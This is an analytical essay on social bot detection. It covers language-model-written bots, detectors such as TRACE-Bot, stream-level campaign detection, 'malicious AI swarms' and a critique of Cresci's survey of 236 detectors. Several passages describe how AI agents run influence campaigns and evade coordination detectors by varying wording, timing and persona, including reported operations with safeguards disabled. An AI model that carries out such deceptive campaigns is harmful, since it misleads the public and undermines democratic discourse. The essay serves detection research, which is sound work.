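Ferrara (2023) warned in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* that language models would weaken detectors that rely on the text of posts. Such detectors could look for clumsy grammar and a small vocabulary, but these flaws came from the templates and simple programs that operators used, and language models remove them.

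Repeated wording is just as easy to remove. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) uses "CopyPasta" for a campaign that repeats one message word for word and "AIPasta" for one in which a model rewords the message each time. Spammers have used free software to reword messages since at least 2011, but a language model can also change the tone, argument and supposed author. These changes defeat detectors that look for near-identical text.

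Better writing doesn't change an account's creation date, make strangers follow it or alter when it posts, though an operator can randomise the posting schedule separately. The accounts still share targets because they have to promote the same sites or people.

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) gives another reason why coordination is hard to hide. It found similar patterns in fake grassroots campaigns in many countries and attributed them partly to paid workers, who have little motivation to invent a distinct personality for each account or to vary what it does. Language models weaken this explanation, because a program needs no motivation to write a thousand different characters. The study's other reason still applies, since any information campaign has to coordinate its message.

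### TRACE-Bot and the accounts' profiles

Researchers now have detectors designed for such bots. In April 2026, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, presented one that judges single accounts. It processes each account in three steps:

1. GPT-2, an older language model, converts the text in the profile into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network processes the account's other data. These include its follower counts, the output of two detectors of machine-written text, and how far a compression program can shrink its sequence of tweets, replies and retweets. Repetitive sequences shrink more.
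3. A final network combines the two results and labels the account.

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on the fox8 accounts and on BotSim-24, a collection that includes 1,906 bots from a simulation. TRACE-Bot classified 98.5% of the 456 fox8 test accounts correctly, making seven mistakes, two fewer than the best existing detector. Its accuracy on BotSim-24 was 97.5%.

The team also removed parts of the data to see which ones mattered:

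| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text-detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests of TRACE-Bot, profile data alone did as well as all three kinds of data together on one collection and better on the other. These results don't support their conclusion that TRACE-Bot needs all three.

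The profiles may be so informative because of how Yang and Menczer built the fox8 collection. They took its human accounts from four older collections, gathered years before ChatGPT, to be sure that people had written the tweets. So any account in fox8 that joined Twitter after those collections were gathered had to be a bot, as did any whose profile mentioned a recent cryptocurrency trend. TRACE-Bot's data include both the joining date and the profile text. Like the "earthquake" rule for the 2017 collection, these clues would be useless on a fresh sample of accounts.

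The training and test accounts also came from the same botnet or the same simulation. Training on one collection and testing on the other would have shown whether TRACE-Bot can recognise an unfamiliar operator's bots, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this. They acknowledge that they tested it only on English-language Twitter data and didn't thoroughly evaluate it on older kinds of bot.

### Detecting bots from account history

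*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, June 2026) tested how well a detector could identify bots without using text. Katyal, an independent researcher, used 2,432 Twitter accounts that others had collected in 2017 and 2018 and labelled by hand, 43% of them as bots. A random forest classified each account separately using 24 features, including its age, posts per day, ratio of accounts followed to followers, and the digits in its username.

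This classifier had an AUC of 0.977. A second one, which used 12 features of the profile description and a single tweet, had an AUC of 0.830. Combining all the features gave 0.981. On a held-out set, the first classifier, which used no text, wrongly flagged 14 of 416 people as bots and missed 37 of 314 bots.

Katyal then simulated operators who make their bots' text more like people's. One program edited the bots' tweets to contain about as many links, hashtags and mentions as people's tweets and removed long runs of capital letters. This lowered the text classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. Replacing the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts lowered the AUC to 0.466, slightly worse than chance. The other classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests because it didn't use the text.

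The first result therefore matters more than the test of resistance, but it probably overstates how well the method works, because the human accounts were far from typical. Twitter had verified 46% of them, at a time when verification was mostly for well-known people, and they had a geometric mean of about 9,800 followers, compared with about 175 for the bots. Public figures are much easier to distinguish from bots than ordinary users are. Verification is also weaker evidence now, as Katyal notes, because X has sold it since late 2022.

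Katyal's experiment used no language models. Katyal explains that there was no public collection of confirmed bots run by language models, although the fox8 collection comes close and had been available since 2023. Fox8 would have been a hard test of account age as a way to tell bots from people, because most of its accounts were over seven years old. In Katyal's data, bot accounts averaged about four years old and human accounts between six and seven.

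As the age of the fox8 accounts suggests, the main loophole is that operators can buy old accounts. In 2013, Yang's team considered this too expensive for most spammers, but Katyal describes it as a documented practice. Katyal suggests looking instead for abrupt changes, such as a quiet hobbyist who starts posting only coordinated political messages. That could expose some purchased accounts, but the 2026 experiment used no data on how accounts changed over time.

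### Looking for campaigns in streams of posts

Text detectors can still be useful if researchers don't have to rely on the classification of each post. *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) found that simple similarity measures no longer detect campaigns written by language models, but that unreliable classifiers can, provided that a large amount of artificial text appears at the same time.

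Suppose a detector flags 10% of posts by people and 60% of posts by language models. On a day with 1,000 human posts about a topic, a campaign adds 100 machine-written ones. The detector flags about 100 human posts and 60 machine-written ones. Because people wrote most of the flagged posts, a flag is not strong evidence against any single post. But if people had written all 1,100 posts, the detector would have flagged about 110, and chance would usually change that number by only about ten. A total of 160 is therefore strong evidence of something unusual.

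Christian Grimme developed this approach in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (2026), which PLOS ONE published on 25 November. Grimme had already argued in 2018 for detecting orchestrated activity instead of automation. The new method searches for "micro-campaigns" and assesses groups of posts instead of single accounts. A text detector first scores every message, and the program then combines the scores by time, by user and by topic.

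To test the combined method, Grimme had a GPT model write messages and mixed them into real streams of posts, so he knew which ones were artificial. The best text detector was based on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. The combined method recovered clear patterns from the simulated campaigns. On posts from the 2024 US presidential election, it found growing amounts of machine-written content and signs of coordination across users, periods and emerging topics.

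The simulated campaigns are stronger evidence than the election posts, because nobody has a reliable list of which election posts a language model wrote. Combining scores cancels random errors but not systematic ones. If short replies get high scores, as they did in the fox8 study, a topic that attracts many short replies could look like a campaign. A rise in scores over several months could also come from ordinary people using ChatGPT to polish their posts.

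### Swarms that don't post alike

Fox8 used ChatGPT to write, but apparently followed fixed rules for everything else. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, consider what happens if language models also make the decisions. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents with five properties:

- The agents keep persistent identities and memories.
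- They work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement and to people's responses.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

According to the paper, which Menczer co-wrote, such a swarm could evade older group detectors, which look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. The agents could post at different times, use local slang and try many versions of a message to see which spreads best. One agent might complain about prices while another jokes about a minister, with both pushing readers towards the same view of an election.

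The swarm's shared goal should still leave some trace, which is easier to detect in a larger swarm. Under a formula from Iannucci and colleagues, a group of 1,000 among 10,000 accounts can in theory be detected with less than a quarter of the average coordination score needed for a group of 100. But the less similar the accounts are, the more the swarm resembles sincere supporters, who also share a goal. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train their agents to imitate real grassroots movements, and they describe detection as a way to make attacks costlier, not to stop them all.

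Researchers have started to build test environments for this problem. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulates discussion of a crisis on the messaging service Telegram and adds campaign channels run by language models. Each campaign channel copies the voice and activity rate of a real channel and responds to the same feed as the simulated ordinary channels. The evaluation also checks whether a detector wrongly flags the ordinary channels of one political side more often than those of another, since such a detector may have learned to recognize political views instead of coordination.

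### Have swarms appeared?

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues judged that there was "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed networks of invented personas, so fox8 was not a swarm by that standard. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge while models translate, vary the messages and maintain the personas.

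A month earlier, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) had reported something close to a swarm in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, an article in The New York Times. They wrote that groups in Iran, China and Israel used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, post on them and coordinate the messages with little human involvement. The agents ran on freely available Chinese models. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards, so those agents were unlikely to post refusals like the ones that gave fox8 away.

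The report doesn't necessarily contradict the October judgement, because its sources called the campaigns crude, and a campaign can automate every stage without adapting to how people respond. In *KI-Agenten betreiben offenbar autonome Netzwerke falscher Social-Accounts*, a summary for the Austrian fact-checking group Mimikama, Wannenmacher (2026) notes that much of the attribution came from unnamed officials and that technical details were limited. Meta confirmed that it had found coordinated fake activity and said its automated systems had already removed many of the accounts. IntelEye, an Israeli company, said it had bought 10,000 accounts for testing, and AI agents reportedly ran about 1,000 of them. The company denied conducting influence operations.

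In August 2026, X reported some 200,000 inauthentic accounts, a much larger number, but the total can't establish whether swarms exist. An account can be inauthentic because a person runs it under a false name, a simple script reposts links from it, or an AI agent controls it. The total counts these accounts together, so it doesn't show how many used language models or whether any of them adapted without human direction.

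The effect of a working swarm is also unclear. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. The 2025 paper on swarms cites research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. That research found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

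The lack of clear evidence for swarms is only weak evidence that they don't exist. Yang and Menczer found fox8 through its mistakes, and outside researchers have since lost most of their access to data from X. A swarm that worked as described would avoid obvious mistakes and vary its behaviour, so the first swarms researchers can document will probably be crude.

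## The count of 236 detectors behind the three-period history

In his 2020 survey, Cresci collected 236 bot detectors published since 2010 to support his outline of three periods. He sorted them by hand and plotted how many new detectors of each kind appeared each year. The survey is the main quantitative evidence that the field moved from detecting single accounts to detecting groups and then began to adopt adversarial methods.

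### Two scales

The first scale records whether a detector judges single accounts or groups. The second records its method, which can be heuristic (simple rules), crowdsourced (human judgement), supervised, unsupervised or adversarial.

Cresci explains the sorting with two examples. Ruan's detector of hijacked accounts counts as a single-account detector because it profiles each account using only that account's own actions, and as unsupervised because it looks for anomalies. Digital DNA is also classed as unsupervised, but it counts as a group detector because it compares accounts with one another.

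Cresci noticed two patterns while sorting the detectors. Nearly all those that analysed networks, such as who follows or retweets whom, fell into the group category. Every detector that used only the text of posts was supervised and judged accounts one at a time.

The first scale is fairly clear, but the categories on the second overlap. The paper that Cresci uses as his digital DNA example also presents the supervised variant, and SybilRank is semi-supervised. Wu's group trained a supervised classifier on bots generated by a GAN, so their detector is both supervised and adversarial. GenBot doesn't detect bots, but Cresci cites it as one of the papers that began the adversarial trend.

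### What the count found

| Kind of detector | New detectors per year |
|---|---|
| Group | Outnumbered single-account detectors for the first time in 2018 |
| Supervised | Kept increasing from 2012 |
| Unsupervised | Rose from 2013, then levelled off from 2017 |
| Adversarial | First appeared in 2018–19 |
| Heuristic or crowdsourced | Few throughout |

The total number of new detectors also rose every year from 2015. Together, these findings suggest that the extra group detectors in 2018 probably used mostly supervised learning, though Cresci doesn't say so. The total rose that year and group detectors outnumbered the others for the first time, so there must have been more new group detectors than in 2017. But the number of new unsupervised detectors had stopped growing. Unless unsupervised methods were switching from single accounts to groups, most of the extra group detectors must have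 used another method, and adversarial work had barely begun.

*Detecting Malicious Social Bots* (Cresci, 2019) described a single switch from supervised, single-account methods to unsupervised, group ones. The 2020 count, which separates the two changes, shows that researchers proposed more group detectors but did not give up supervised learning.

However, the count gives numbers of detectors, not shares, and almost any kind of detector can increase in number in a growing field. If researchers published 25 detectors one year, 20 of them supervised, and 50 a few years later, 30 of them supervised, the number of supervised detectors would rise by half while their share fell from 80% to 60%. Supervised learning could therefore have become relatively less common even as it grew.

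The 2018 crossover may also have been narrow. Cresci plots the yearly numbers on a graph but doesn't state them or the size of the gap. The decade averaged only about 24 new detectors a year, although later years had more. If a year had 32 group detectors and 28 single-account ones, relabelling three borderline papers would reverse the order.

Cresci had described the balance differently in the 2019 chapter, where he wrote that most newly published detectors were still "traditional", meaning that they judged accounts one at a time, usually with supervised learning, though the gap was narrowing. He may have changed his mind after collecting more papers. The descriptions may also differ because the chapter put supervised learning and single-account detection in one category, which left no obvious place for group detectors that use supervised learning.

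### Publication, use and accuracy

Each detector counts once, however many people used it. Botometer and SynchroTrap would have no more weight than a program that its inventors ran once on an old dataset. Systems that platforms built but never described in public can't appear. The count therefore shows what researchers chose to publish, and the balance among the detectors in use could have been quite different.

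The count also doesn't show which kind of detector worked better. In the 2019 chapter, Cresci acknowledged that nobody had systematically measured how much group methods improved detection. As preliminary evidence, he cited two comparisons in which methods he had helped develop did better. Digital DNA beat older detectors by an average of 0.37 in F1, and RTbust beat Botometer by 0.44.

A detector's published accuracy is also a poor guide, because researchers usually test it under favourable conditions. Most existing detectors had been tested on only one kind of bot, in data from one period. In Cresci's view, researchers have many detectors but don't know how good any of them is. He proposes also testing them against other kinds of bot and against later versions of the same bots.

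The problem remained in 2025. In the longer version of their reply to Hays's team, Cresci and colleagues write that there are now so many detectors that it is hard to tell which are best. A team with a new detector can therefore choose to compare it with weak ones on convenient datasets. Many new detectors still rely partly on obsolete training data.

### Who did the sorting

Cresci had a stake in the result, since he helped to develop digital DNA, RTbust and GenBot, and the survey recommends unsupervised methods, a focus on coordination and designs that allow for adversaries. He doesn't explain how he searched for papers or say whether a second person sorted them independently. When his team labelled bots for the digital DNA tests, they did report how often two people agreed. The survey cites only about 40 works, so readers can't use it to check how most of the 236 detectors were sorted.

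This is a reason to be cautious about borderline cases, but probably not to dismiss the count, since it is usually easy to tell whether a detector compares accounts. The steady rise of supervised detectors also goes against Cresci's recommendations, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate it. He concedes that a different set of papers would give slightly different numbers, but considers the overall picture reliable.

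Which papers were counted could matter more than how they were labeled. A search for "bot" would miss many papers about "sybils", "spammers" or "fake accounts", terms common in the security research that produced several early group methods. If the search missed them, the count would make the move to groups look later than it was.

### When did the move to groups begin?

Cresci dates the group approach from 2012–13 in the survey, but Cresci and colleagues had dated it from 2013 in their 2017 test of detectors. The 2017 paper's list of "emerging" methods begins with CopyCatch and includes SynchroTrap and digital DNA. Its list of "established" work includes SybilRank, from 2012, and a 2011 analysis of other defences that use social networks to find false identities. Cresci and colleagues note that both lists are incomplete.

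The two papers evidently define group methods differently. In the 2017 paper, these are detectors that treat a group as a whole and search for coordinated or synchronised behaviour. SybilRank doesn't do this, because it ranks accounts by how much trust reaches them through their friendships. Under the 2020 sorting rule, though, nearly every network analysis is a group method, so SybilRank would move from the old approach to the new one. The defences that researchers were analysing in 2011 would probably move too, which would make the group approach almost as old as the field.

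Chu's work on spam campaigns creates a similar problem. It classified whole groups of accounts in 2012, but with labels and a random forest. It belongs to the group approach if that means classifying groups rather than single accounts, but not if it requires a new algorithm designed for the purpose, which the 2017 paper also emphasises.

*Social Media Bot Detection Research*, a literature review by Rodič (2025), gives a third date, around 2014, for methods that detect coordinated behaviour. Rodič takes the date from a 2023 paper by Di Paolo, Petrocchi and Spognardi. Petrocchi and Spognardi had worked with Cresci on GenBot, so the date is not independent evidence.

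The start of the adversarial period depends even more on definitions. Cresci allows three kinds of adversarial example: simulated bots, bots that researchers build for an experiment, and real bots that already evade current detectors. The first two kinds fit a start in 2018–19 fairly well, although Grimme's team had run Botometer on its own bots in 2017. But as early as 2011, Yang's team had tested published detectors on real spammers who were evading them. If that work counts, the adversarial approach predates most of the group methods it is supposed to have followed.

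The order of the three periods therefore depends partly on using "group" only for methods that look for similar behaviour, and "adversarial" only for tests with simulated or purpose-built bots. Both choices are defensible, and they also match the methods that Cresci's own teams developed.

### Different communities, different detectors

The number of papers can change without any researcher changing their approach. Cresci observes that research communities tend to keep to the methods they know. Researchers in natural language processing study what accounts write, so they mostly build supervised classifiers that judge one account at a time, while those who study complex networks prefer methods that analyse the connections among accounts.

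The count doesn't show whether researchers switched from single-account to group detection, because it doesn't record who proposed each detector or what they had worked on before. Suppose language researchers publish ten single-account detectors every year, while network researchers publish five group detectors one year and fifteen a few years later. Group detectors would overtake single-account ones even though no researcher had switched. Sorting the papers by research community, or following individual teams over time, would help show whether researchers changed methods.

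Some teams did move from single accounts to groups. Chu classified single accounts in 2010 and campaigns in 2012. Several Botometer developers later worked on coordination networks, but the team also kept developing its single-account classifier, releasing a new version in the same year that some members published a general method for finding coordinated groups.

The division between communities also left gaps. In 2020, Cresci found almost no detectors that analysed the text of whole groups of accounts without using labelled data. Some later work comes close to doing this. Rodič mentions InfoShield, a 2021 method that looks for clusters of near-duplicate text. Grimme's search for micro-campaigns combines text scores across many accounts, but the scores come from a trained classifier.

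Social scientists mostly choose among existing detectors, so they face a different problem. Meng, Wang and Peng (2026), in *Navigating Ambiguities*, reviewed recent studies in communication research and found that the detection method often didn't suit the kind of bot being studied. For example, a method that looks for coordinated accounts is a bad choice for finding bots that work alone. The number of detectors that computer scientists publish is a poor guide to whether other researchers pick the right one.

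### Did adversarial methods take over?

Cresci noticed that unsupervised methods levelled off at about the time adversarial ones appeared, and suggested that adversarial methods might replace them. The evidence for this was weak even in 2020. The levelling-off began in 2017, before the first papers he classes as adversarial, so those papers can't have started it. The count also covers only the first year or two of adversarial work, too short a period to establish a trend.

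Later reviews give little sign that adversarial methods became dominant. Rodič searched five databases, collected 534 publications and selected 49 for close analysis. The review has separate sections for crowdsourcing, machine learning, deep learning, behavioural analysis and graph-based methods, but none for adversarial methods, and GANs appear under deep learning. The section on the latest developments covers detectors that combine several kinds of data, such as text and connections, and detectors that use large language models.

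Rodič also reports that supervised learning is the most popular kind of machine learning for bot detection, while unsupervised and semi-supervised methods are gaining attention. But the review's conclusion describes a move from supervised to unsupervised learning and then to adversarial methods, which is closer to Cresci's history than to the review's own findings. Rodič also writes there that adversarial training can "finally" let researchers act before new bots appear, much as Cresci did five years earlier.

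The review can't replace Cresci's count. Its original search included fake news and influencers, so not all 534 publications are about bots, and the selection favoured papers that others had already cited. The final 49 include earlier reviews as well as new detectors. The review is also not a fully independent check on the count, because 12 of the 49 cite Cresci's survey and 18 cite the 2017 test.

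Meng and colleagues compared four major approaches, which are rules, supervised learning, unsupervised learning and large language models. They tested these on 4,071 bots and 6,386 people from Bluesky, found strengths and weaknesses in each, and recommended using several together. The first three approaches match categories in Cresci's count, but the fourth is language models rather than the adversarial methods his forecast might have led readers to expect.

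Cresci's broader outline has lasted better than his forecast. *Evolution of Malicious Social Bot Detection* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the history in its subtitle as a move from individual profiling to group analysis "and beyond".

Such reviews may understate the influence of adversarial research because other kinds of detectors also use its methods. A team can train a supervised classifier on generated bots, or test a graph-based detector against simulated attacks, and a reviewer who gives each paper one label may file both under the detector's main method. Even then, adversarial methods would be adding to supervised learning rather than replacing it.

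By 2025 some advocates of the approach were less hopeful. Three of GenBot's four creators co-wrote Cresci and colleagues' reply to Hays's team. Without making an exception for adversarial methods, they concluded that no technical advance so far had greatly reduced the problem of malicious bots in the long term, and thought it reasonable to expect the same of future advances.

### Where graph neural networks belong

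Graph neural networks became common after Cresci's count and are hard to place on his scales. Ferrara lists them under deep learning, while Rodič discusses them with other graph-based methods. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) cites many detectors that use them, and new graph-based detectors such as *SAHG* (2026) continue to appear.

Many of these detectors learn from TwiBot-20 or TwiBot-22, two collections of labelled Twitter accounts and the connections between them. According to Rodič, TwiBot-22 was five times as large as any earlier collection. It has four types of item and fourteen types of relation between them, so a detector can, for instance, treat following someone differently from being followed.

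A graph neural network that trains on these labels is supervised on the method scale, but it is harder to place on the other scale. Cresci's rule about network analysis would make it a group detector. So would the reasoning behind his first example, since the result doesn't depend only on the account's own actions. But the model labels each account separately and doesn't need to find a set of accounts that behave alike, so it could flag a bot that acts alone.

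One round of a simple graph neural network shows how thin the dividing line is:

new description = f(A × own features + B × average of neighbours' features)

A and B are sets of weights that the network learns from labelled accounts, and f is a simple fixed function. Suppose an account follows three others, which have 100, 200 and 600 followers. The average is 300, and the network combines it with the account's own follower count. Yang's 2013 classifier already used this average as a feature, yet Cresci treats it as a single-account detector. The graph neural network differs mainly in that it repeats the step and learns the weights for combining the values.

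These detectors therefore seem best described as supervised classifiers of single accounts that use information about the surrounding network. Under Cresci's rule, however, they would count as supervised group detectors. This choice alone could determine whether a new tally shows group methods far outnumbering single-account methods after 2020 or single-account methods recovering.

Some evidence suggests that the network information helps. Feng and colleagues, who created TwiBot-22, ran 35 detectors on nine collections, a much broader comparison than the 2017 test of five detectors. Rodič reports that the five best detectors on both TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 used graphs, and that graph-based methods beat the average by 13.8% on the first and 8.2% on the second.

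The comparison has weaknesses too. Most of the other collections don't record connections, so it's unclear whether the advantage holds more widely. Feng's group had also developed two of the leading graph-based detectors, BotRGCN and RGT. TwiBot-22's labels come from weak supervision, in which programs typically combine several imperfect sources, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with those programs. The detectors were also trained and tested on accounts from the same collection, so the comparison doesn't test them on unfamiliar botnets.

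Scores were 2.7% lower on TwiBot-22 than on TwiBot-20, which Rodič reports as a sign that bots had become more sophisticated. The two datasets also differ in size and in how their creators chose and labeled accounts, and any of these differences could explain such a small drop.

LMBot, a 2024 detector by Cai and colleagues, doesn't fit either value of the first scale because it learns from the connections between accounts but then classifies each account without looking up its neighbours. During training, a graph neural network passes on what it has learned from these connections to a language model, which does the classifying. LMBot took 60 milliseconds to process 20 accounts, while graph-based detectors needed about 400 seconds because they had to fetch the neighbours' data through Twitter's API.
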